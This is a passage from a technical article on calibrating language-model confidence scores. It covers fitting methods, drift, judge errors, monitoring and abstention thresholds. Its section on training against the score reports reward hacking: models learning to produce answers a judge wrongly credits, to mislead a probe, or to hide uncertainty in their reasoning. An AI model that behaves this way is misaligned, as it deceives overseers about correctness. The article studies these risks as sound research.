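On the 397 questions where the seven models' results differed, Pinocchio's AUROC within each question averaged 0.726, compared with 0.5 for a calibrator that ignored the answers. To check whether Pinocchio was simply giving stronger models higher scores, Hayes and colleagues swapped in other models' answers while keeping the original model's name. The AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the signal came from the answers.

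A calibrator can combine such inputs with the model's own score. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, did this for a model that finds answers in a passage. On one pair of datasets, using the model's own score, the system could answer 49% of questions while keeping those answers 80% accurate. A calibrator with 17 simple features, such as the top few probabilities and the answer's length, raised this share to 53% at the same accuracy. Adding a numerical summary of the question and passage from the model's last layer raised it to 59%. The calibrator was a set of decision trees that took minutes to train.

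A calibrator can also take agreement among repeated answers as input. In *Graph-Based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and measured how similar each pair was. They then trained a network to predict correctness from these similarities alone. They argue that agreement rises with the probability of being right but isn't equal to it, so the network needs correctness labels. The drawback is that the model must still generate 30 answers to every question once the calibrator is in use.

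The answers can also come from different models. Xia and colleagues trained a calibrator that takes answers from five large models at once. For Gemma 2, this improved the Brier score by 0.007 to 0.012 with three of the four prompts and made it slightly worse with the other. This gain is small given that it requires running four more large models.

### Fitting with a proper loss

Cross-entropy is the usual choice of proper loss. Hayes and colleagues' calibrator reads the question and answer and then chooses between two tokens, one for "incorrect" and one for "correct". Its confidence is

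$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the scores of the "correct" and "incorrect" tokens. Training applies cross-entropy to this one choice. Reading off the probability worked much better than asking the trained calibrator to write a number, with AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.749.

Xia and colleagues also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to answers the calibrator already classifies well. It performed best in more of their comparisons than cross-entropy did, though for Gemma 2 the Brier scores of single-model calibrators differed by no more than 0.005. Focal loss is not proper. With their settings, the expected loss for answers that are right 90% of the time is lowest at a confidence of about 0.69. Focal loss may have helped because a network fitted on only 2,000 answers tends to be overconfident, and the underconfidence it introduces partly offsets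 this. They also tested a loss that depends only on how the answers are ranked. Adding the same amount to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so it can't set the level of confidence. The developer has to rescale the scores after training with either focal loss or the ranking loss.

Ulmer and colleagues changed the training target instead. Their method, APRICOT, groups similar questions and finds the share of each group that the answering model got right. It then trains the calibrator to predict this share from a question and answer, using squared error. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.06 with these targets and 0.14 with ordinary correctness labels. The comparison isn't a fair test of the targets, because the calibrator trained on ordinary labels gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. GPT-3.5 was right 85% of the time, so equal weighting would greatly lower that calibrator's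 confidence.

The group targets also squeeze confidence towards the middle, although they still rank right answers above wrong ones. Most groups contained only three questions. If the model gets the other two right 58% of the time, a certainly right answer has an average target of (1 + 2 × 0.58)/3, or 0.72, and a certainly wrong one has an average target of 0.39. Correctness labels with unweighted cross-entropy are simpler and don't have this problem.

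### Rescaling the output

Even a calibrator trained with a proper loss can be overconfident on new questions, because it has partly memorised the training set. The developer therefore fits a curve from its scores to correctness on the rescaling set. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve,

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

where $s$ is the score and the developer fits the two numbers $A$ and $B$. It works best when $s$ is the log-odds of the original confidence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because setting $A=1$ and $B=0$ then leaves a good score alone. Ulmer and colleagues used the probability itself, which makes this impossible. In one case, their Platt scaling raised the ECE of Vicuna's text probabilities from 0.05 to 0.08 and confined the results to a narrow range.

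Isotonic regression uses the merging algorithm described earlier to fit a step curve. The table shows the results of both methods on 200 invented answers, 40 at each score.

| Calibrator's score | Right answers out of 40 | Accuracy | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
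| 0.9 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.50 between the second and third rows, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both the value 42/80, or 0.525. No other pair is out of order. The Platt curve, with $A=0.74$ and $B=-0.37$, gives the two rows different probabilities. This is reasonable because each accuracy has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the dip could easily be chance.

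Platt scaling needs less data than isotonic regression because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't follow a curve shaped very differently from a sigmoid. Isotonic regression can follow any increasing curve, but has to estimate the height of each step from the answers in it. If the five highest-scoring answers all happen to be right, the top step is 1.0. Hayes and colleagues prevented this by limiting the isotonic output to between 0.01 and 0.99. Isotonic regression also gives every answer on a step the same confidence, and these ties reduced Pinocchio's average AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866 in one test.

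Platt scaling and isotonic regression each removed most of the calibration error with about 100 graded answers. For four models that were not in Pinocchio's training data, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.08 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.06. For subjects not in the training data, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.27 to 0.05 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.08. With so few answers, the developer could start with Platt scaling and switch to isotonic regression only if it does better in cross-validation on the rescaling set.

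*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves an upper limit on the method's calibration error that holds for any data. Such a limit is possible because labels of only 0 or 1 restrict how many steps the curve can have. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about 64 times as many answers. With a few hundred answers, it guarantees almost nothing, and the developer has to rely on the test set.

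The test set stays unused until the calibrator, its inputs and its curve are final. If a developer tries 20 equally good calibrators on the test set and each measured AUROC has an independent error of about 0.03, the highest will be too high by about 0.06 on average. The actual inflation is smaller because all 20 are scored on the same answers, so their errors are correlated. Choosing the calibrator on the rescaling set or a separate validation set avoids this inflation.

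### Fitting without correctness labels

Developers who have many questions but no reference answers can train a calibrator to predict whether the answering model will agree with itself, as Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) do in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. The model answers each question twice, and the label is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. One pair gives little information about a single question, but the calibrator learns the average chance of agreement across pairs with similar scores. If 70 of 100 such pairs match, that average is about 70%.

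The method fits a logistic regression on the model's internal states to half of the questions, then uses isotonic regression on the other half. In use, the model answers each question only once. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, with 400 questions for fitting in each.

| Source of confidence | Correctness labels | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.222 |
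| Calibrator trained on agreement | No | 0.083 | 0.685 | 0.162 |
| Calibrator trained on correctness | Yes | 0.051 | 0.732 | 0.147 |
| Agreement with 100 more answers | No | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.125 |

Training on agreement gave much of the calibration improvement that correctness labels gave. Skipping the separate rescaling step and using all 400 questions for the regression roughly doubled the ECE. The method also works without the answering model's internal states. With five answers per training question, it reached an AUROC of 0.705 using another model's numerical summaries of the text, compared with 0.708 using the internal states. Measuring agreement directly, rather than predicting it, distinguished correct from incorrect answers far better but requires 100 extra answers per question.

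A calibrator trained this way cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, every pair matches and the calibrator learns to assign high confidence to that answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. More unlabelled questions don't help, because the data doesn't show which repeated answers are correct.

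The difference between how often a model's answers agree and how often they are right depends on the task. With 100 extra answers, Zollo and colleagues could measure agreement almost exactly, so most of the remaining ECE came from this difference. The remaining ECE was 0.037 in mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. A small graded sample would reveal the difference and let the developer correct the overall level of confidence. If 80 of 100 answers that the model always repeats are right, rescaling would lower their confidence from nearly 1 to 0.8, but it would not identify the 20 wrong ones. Identifying them takes a calibrator trained on correctness labels or a judge with other knowledge.

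## Checking that the calibrator holds where it is used

A good result on the test set shows that a calibrator works on answers like the ones the developer graded. Five assumptions have to hold for its confidence estimates to stay accurate in use.

| Assumption | How its failure shows |
|---|---|
| Questions in use resemble those in the fitting data | On new topics, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right much more or much less than 80% of the time |
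| The answering model stays the same | Accuracy at each confidence level changes on a fixed set of questions |
| The grader and the users agree on what counts as correct | People who check confident answers disagree with the grader's marks |
| Calibration holds within each group that matters | Confidence is too high for some topics or languages and too low for others, although the average is right |
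| Nobody uses the score to choose between several answers or to train the answering model | Chosen answers are right less often than single answers with the same confidence, or scores rise during training while accuracy does not |

A test set from the same source as the training set will usually miss these failures. Detecting them takes graded answers from real use.

### Unfamiliar questions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for fitting and the data met in use. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured its effect on a version of BERT trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages, using the SQuAD dataset. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% of those in five other datasets. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.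 On a mixture of questions, a single probability threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions.

The calibrator was a set of decision trees that used the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset that was new to both the model and the calibrator. Some versions also trained on an extra dataset, which was always different from the new one in the test.

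| Source of confidence | Coverage with 80% of released answers right |
|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 48.2% |
| The same, with the extra dataset added to the model's training | 51.8% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the answers | 74.9% |

Examples of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions helped the calibrator mainly with other, similar questions. The gains were largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both take their passages from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The calibrator had almost no advantage over the model's own probabilities when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from elsewhere. It seems to have worked largely by telling familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, partly through passage length.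 Passage length would not help it recognize a new source whose passages were as long as SQuAD's.

### What calibrators learn about new topics

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. The study used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. A linear probe on an adapted copy of each model took a question and its options as input and estimated the probability the original model would give to the right option. The researchers kept whole topics out of training. For example, the medical training data covered 18 categories, including surgery and anatomy, and the test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

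They compared the probe's confidence with the model's accuracy, meaning the probability it gave to the right option, and with its output consistency:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

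On topics kept out of training, the probe's confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.04 for the percentages the models stated before training. But on science and medicine, it followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The probe gave high confidence on many questions where the model nearly always chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

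In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test topic was multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is close to training topics such as multiplication by two-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic models on science and medicine, the models' confidence again followed consistency. The researchers also used embeddings to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the nearest training questions. At greater distances, confidence tended to be closer to consistency relative to accuracy (correlation 0.49).

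The order in which the models learned fits this pattern. Their confidence began to follow consistency early in training. It later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the science and medical training questions, but kept following consistency on new topics. A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen steady improvement.

A model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one, and its internal states may look the same in both cases. Correctness labels help on the topics they cover, because they show which confident answers tend to be wrong there. On other topics, the probe has little to use besides the model's own confidence. A calibrator trained on correctness labels can therefore behave on new topics much like the one Zollo and colleagues trained on agreement, and miss the mistakes that the model repeats every time.

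The experiment covered only models that answered without reasoning, and the probe made its estimate before any answer existed. A calibrator that reads the answer might do better. Relying on consistency is also usually useful. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that models carrying out multi-step tasks succeeded on 82% to 87% of them when repeated runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41% to 65% when the runs took four or more. On the 36 hardest tasks, however, the more consistent runs did worse for three of the four models.

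### Whether an outside calibrator catches repeated mistakes

An outside calibrator can catch a confident mistake if it has learned the right fact, but it may share the answering model's misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family.

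Using a model from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge which of two responses is better, errors are about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

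In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied eight language models as judges of Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to competition-level mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On difficult science questions, the same change cut it by a quarter, so extra judges can help when their mistakes are more varied.

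These studies used general-purpose judges. A calibrator fitted on correctness labels can also learn which topics produce confident mistakes, so it should do better on topics its labels cover. On other topics, an outside calibrator catches only some of these mistakes. The developer can measure how well it catches them by collecting answers that the model gives in all of, say, ten samples, having people grade them, and computing the calibrator's AUROC on that set alone. An AUROC near 0.5 means the calibrator cannot tell the repeated mistakes from the repeated correct answers.

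### Changes in the answering model or the standard of correctness

Suppose an update raises the answering model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but the distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong answers. At every score, the odds that an answer is right rise by a factor of (0.8/0.2)/(0.6/0.4), or about 2.7. Answers given a confidence of 0.6 are now right 80% of the time. Raising $B$, the constant in Platt scaling, would correct this without a new calibrator.

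Better models often make more convincing mistakes. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score answers, to compare wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when each answering model had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed. A developer who grades with software tests has no threshold to adjust. On one set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

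Even a small amount of extra training can change how well a confidence score works. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared scores before and after fine-tuning and reports that they got worse in 35 of 72 cases. The paper calls this a loss of calibration, but its figures are AUROCs, so the scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since this happened in about half the cases, a developer can't predict the effect of an update without testing it.

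The grader and the users can also disagree about what counts as correct. If the grader accepts any answer that contains the right name, the calibrator will learn to give high confidence to a paragraph with the right name and three false claims, which few users would call correct. A grader can also be too strict. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers that were graded as wrong but had received high confidence from their calibrator. In 62 of them, the high confidence was justified, because the answer was a valid alternative or selected only a slightly different span of text from the reference answer.

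### Errors that cancel out across groups

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, each with a confidence of 0.8. Their chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.8, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. But a user who asks only the kind of question that led to the first two answers gets right answers 65% of the time, while a user who asks only the other kind gets them 95% of the time. For each user, the confidence is off by 15 percentage points.

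The paper's stricter condition is that, for every confidence $p$ and every group $s$,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{group}=s)=p$$

Manggala and colleagues grouped question-answer pairs without topic labels by embedding each pair and repeatedly splitting the embeddings so that similar pairs fell together. They then corrected the confidence within each group. On MMLU questions answered by Mistral, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups was 0.64 for one form of stated confidence. Ordinary Platt scaling reduced the gap to 0.26, and their best method reduced it to 0.15.

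Correcting many groups takes many graded answers. With 1,000 answers in total, the paper's theoretical bound requires about 300 per bin to keep the error within 0.1, which allows only three bins. The paper's best method therefore shares information between groups. It fits a logistic curve for each group and pulls the curves towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with few answers. The developer still has to choose groups that are meaningful to users, and a set of similar texts may not match any topic a user would recognise.

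Groups can also overlap, since a question about medical regulations concerns both medicine and law. Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated within each group in a set, even if the groups overlap. A simple algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by the number of answers there. It replaces the confidence of those answers with their observed accuracy and repeats until no large error remains.

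Topic groups can hide errors. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected confidence by topic and then looked at Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. Answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the other 53 answers. The figures imply that the less accurate group had only about 34 answers, but the gap in accuracy is still more than four times its standard error.

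Adding groups defined by such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four datasets, compared with correcting by topic alone. The method requires access to the model's written reasoning, which some companies hide. Groups defined by language are easier to check. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, using eight model families and more than 100 languages.

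### Choosing the answer with the best score

Many systems generate several answers to a question and return one with a high score. A calibrator that is accurate for single answers can then be overconfident. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the answering model always gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. The calibrator gives a "high" score to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, independently for each attempt. When the model answers each question once, 80% of the answers with a high score are right, so the developer gives high scores a confidence of 0.8.

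Now suppose the system makes four attempts at each question and returns an answer with a high score if there is one. The chance of at least one high score is $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%, for an easy question and $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, for a hard one. The share of returned answers that are right is then

$$\frac{0.9984}{0.9984+0.5904}\approx 0.63$$

| Attempts per question | Easy questions with an answer returned | Hard questions with an answer returned | Returned answers that are right |
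|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 83% | 55% |
| 16 | 100% | 97% | 51% |

Extra attempts give a wrong answer more chances to get a high score by luck. Low scores on the other attempts are a sign of this, but the system does not use them. If only one of the four answers has a high score, that answer is right 6% of the time. With two high scores it is right 50% of the time, with three 94%, and with four more than 99%. A calibrator that takes all four scores as inputs can distinguish these cases, provided the developer fits it on answers chosen in the same way.

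The drop in accuracy depends on some questions being harder than others. Iyengar derives the chance that a system with $N$ attempts at a given question returns a right answer:

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that an attempt gets a high score, and $a$ is the chance that it gets a high score and is right. The factor in brackets is the chance that the system returns any answer. Returned answers to that question are therefore right with probability $a/s$, however many attempts the system makes. If every attempt at every question had a 50% chance of being right, the confidence of 0.8 would stay accurate. It becomes inaccurate in the example because the extra attempts mostly add answers to hard questions, for which $a/s$ is zero.

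Noise adds to the problem when the system picks the highest score, because a score is more likely to be the highest if noise has raised it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse in its analysis of how systems choose between proposed improvements.

Measured effects range from modest to severe. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model chose the best of 32 answers, and the chosen answers it gave 80% to 90% confidence were right 78% of the time. With 16 answers to choose from, the confidence scores of the chosen answers were too high in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and judge, even though the researchers had calibrated the scores on single answers. Calibrating for the selection procedure in use reduced this overconfidence without retraining any model.

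*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) studied a small model that solved 21% of grade-school maths problems on a single attempt. Accuracy rose to 77% when a perfect judge chose from 32 attempts, but fell to 53% when the researchers flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts and to 29% when they flipped 30%. If the flips were random, a judge with 10% of its verdicts flipped would have been right about 70% of the time when it accepted a single attempt, so choosing from 32 attempts made its approval much less reliable. A "try again" button can have the same effect if users keep pressing it until they see a high confidence.

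### Training against the score

Training the answering model to earn higher scores is a more powerful form of selection, because the model can learn to produce whatever the calibrator wrongly accepts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a fixed model in place of human judges. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the fixed model's judgements, then optimised an answering model against the imitation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the fixed model's score rose at first and then declined as the answering model moved further from its starting point. The relationship between the fixed model's score and the imitation's score was similar whether the researchers trained the answering model or only picked the best of many answers.

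In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a language model as a judge to decide which criteria on a list each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, checked the judge's decisions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria newly credited to the model, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, so its accuracy on the original model's answers poorly predicted its accuracy later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge,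 the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, much lower but still substantial.

These judges marked criteria as met or unmet and did not give calibrated probabilities, but a calibrator could be exploited in the same way. If the calibrator reads internal states, training can also change those states. For a system that writes training tasks, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) prevented this by having the probe read the states of a frozen copy of the model. The model could still learn to write text that misled the probe. The paper also found that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether training with it would succeed.

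The safest course is not to use the calibrator to train the model. Fedorova and colleagues never use their scores as a reward, because that could teach the model to hide signs of uncertainty in its written reasoning. A developer who trains against a learned judge should have people grade samples throughout training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the judge's score rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audited samples reversed the trend. After training, the developer needs a new calibrator fitted on the trained model's answers.

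### Regrading, alarms and refitting

Once the system is in use, the most direct check is to have people regrade a random sample of its answers without seeing the confidence. The sample should include withheld answers, because released answers alone can't show that the threshold is holding back too many right ones. For $n$ answers with confidences $p_i$ and correctness labels $y_i$, the developer can compute

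$$z=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the confidence is calibrated, $z$ will usually lie between −2 and 2. For example, 400 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should include about 320 right ones, with a standard deviation of 8. If only 300 are right, $z$ is −2.5, and chance would produce a deviation that large in about one of 80 samples. Since overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, the developer should repeat the calculation for the main topics and languages and for answers above the threshold. The AUROC on the same sample shows whether the ranking has also deteriorated.

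Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each gave an overall rate of 21%. Lowering the rate for each check to 0.5% reduced the overall rate to 3%. The paper also recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter, since years of good results could otherwise hide a recent problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a test that stays valid however often the developer checks. The test monitors calibration directly, because overconfidence can grow while the error rate stays the same.

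Another option is a running total called a CUSUM chart, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts to calibration. The developer first chooses a failure to watch for, such as the odds of a right answer falling to half of what the confidence implies. An answer at 0.8 would then be right only 67% of the time. For each graded answer, the developer divides the probability of that grade under the failure by its probability under good calibration, then adds the logarithm of the result to the total. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer adds ln(0.67/0.8), or −0.18, and a wrong one adds ln(0.33/0.2), or 0.51. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative and triggers an alarm when it passes a set limit, so a run of confident errors triggers the alarm quickly.

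Grading takes time, so the developer can also monitor signals that need no labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, describes a method that estimates calibration from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk score. For a question-answering system, similar signals include the average confidence, the mix of topics and the distance of new questions from the fitting data. Given the results of Yax and colleagues, distance is especially useful because it indicates where confidence may reflect how consistent the answers are instead of how accurate they are. None of these signals can show that an answer the model gives confidently and repeatedly is wrong, so they are best used to decide which answers to grade next.

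After every update to the answering model, the developer should have the new version answer a fixed set of private questions, grade the answers and run the old calibrator on them. If the AUROC has not fallen and only the level of confidence has changed, rescaling is enough, just as 5% of a new dataset was enough to correct the shared calibrator of Xiao and colleagues. If the AUROC has fallen, the calibrator needs new training data from the updated model. A company that sells access to a model may change it without notice, so developers who use such a model should also run the fixed questions regularly.

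The fixed questions also need replacing occasionally as users' questions change. *BAS* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct several models' overconfidence on SimpleQA, but warns that the benefit in practice depends on how well the graded answers represent the ones the system gives users.

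## Deciding which answers to release, and the alternative of retraining the model

Once confidence is calibrated on answers from real use, the developer can choose the threshold by deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one scores $-t$ and a withheld one scores 0, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

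$$p(1-t)-(1-p)t=p-t$$

so the system should release it when $p$ is greater than $t$. Under this rule, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ times as much as a right answer is worth. That is the same amount at $t=0.5$, three times as much at 0.75 and nine times as much at 0.9. A developer who thinks that one wrong answer cancels out four right ones should set the threshold at 0.8.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general rule that a system should withhold an answer when the expected loss from giving it is greater than the loss from withholding it. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system withholds answers at each threshold. For example, if raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 lowers coverage by five percentage points, about 81% of the newly withheld answers were right, so the change removes about four points of right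 answers and one point of errors. With calibrated confidence, a developer can make this calculation without grading any more answers.

The released answers are more accurate on average than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, answers that only just pass are wrong a quarter of the time, but the system also releases answers at 0.95, so the error rate across all released answers is below 25%. Some developers find it easier to set a limit on this rate than to decide how heavily to penalize each mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also covers that case. The best strategy still releases the answers most likely to be right, though it may have to choose at random among answers tied at the threshold.

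If confidence is calibrated, the rule can't lose points on average, because it releases only answers whose chance of being right is above the threshold. A negative average score over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or withheld one. This is the same scoring rule with $t=0$, so a model scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still make up answers, because developers select and tune models by their scores on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded this way and only one could give any credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that the model can guess only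 when its confidence is above the threshold.

A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It also tested a simple method in which a model answers each question twice and withholds its answer if it judges the two replies inconsistent. With no penalty mentioned, this method reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A test of accuracy alone would rate this as worse. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

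Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty, without the second reply, raised its score only to 0.18. When the prompt implied a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores and would have scored higher by never answering. Instructions alone were not enough, so a developer's main options are to filter the answers with a calibrator or to train the answering model to judge its own answers.

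### Testing both options on one model

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both options on Qwen3-14B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used the penalised score at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. A program graded the answers by exact match.

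For the retraining option, the model received a question and a threshold and had to answer or write "IDK". Reinforcement learning then made replies with higher penalised scores more likely. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, so the test thresholds were new to the model. The researchers tried four variants, which differed in three ways:

- whether each update compared replies in groups of four or eight
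- whether the model practised each question at one threshold or at all three
- whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed at 0.75

The calibrator was an adapter on the same model, and the original model still produced the answers. The researchers trained the adapter with cross-entropy on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions, then applied Platt scaling using 500 other questions. They ran each retraining variant and the calibrator with three random seeds.

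They compared these systems with the original model's P(True), also Platt-scaled on the 500 questions. To check whether the calibrator's extra labels alone could explain its results, they also fitted a logistic curve to P(True) using the same 8,000 labels. The table shows scores and coverage averaged over both thresholds and all seeds.

| System | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Released error rate | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Released error rate |
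|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Retrained, groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Retrained, groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Retrained, groups of eight, all thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
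| The same, with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Rescaled P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| P(True) with a curve fitted to the calibrator's labels | 0.024 | 20.1% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate calibrator | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Withholding every answer | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the calibrator released more answers than rescaled P(True), and fewer of them were wrong. Its score was 0.018 higher (99% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.026), and the difference was positive with every seed. The logistic curve gave no such gain because an increasing curve can't improve the ranking of answers, whereas the calibrator improved it, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

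The calibrator's higher average coverage came almost entirely from the stricter of the two thresholds, 0.85. At that threshold, the calibrator released 21% of the 2,000 answers, and 11% of those it released were wrong, while rescaled P(True) released only two answers. At 0.65, both methods released about 40% of the answers, but the error rate among released answers was 16% for the calibrator and 23% for rescaled P(True).

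On NQ-Open, the calibrator also ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. But its score was below zero, so withholding every answer would have scored higher. At the 0.85 threshold, 34% of the answers it released were wrong, and any error rate above 15% loses points overall. The calibrator was overconfident on these questions because Terven and colleagues reused the curve they had fitted on TriviaQA. Refitting it on graded NQ-Open answers might have removed the loss.

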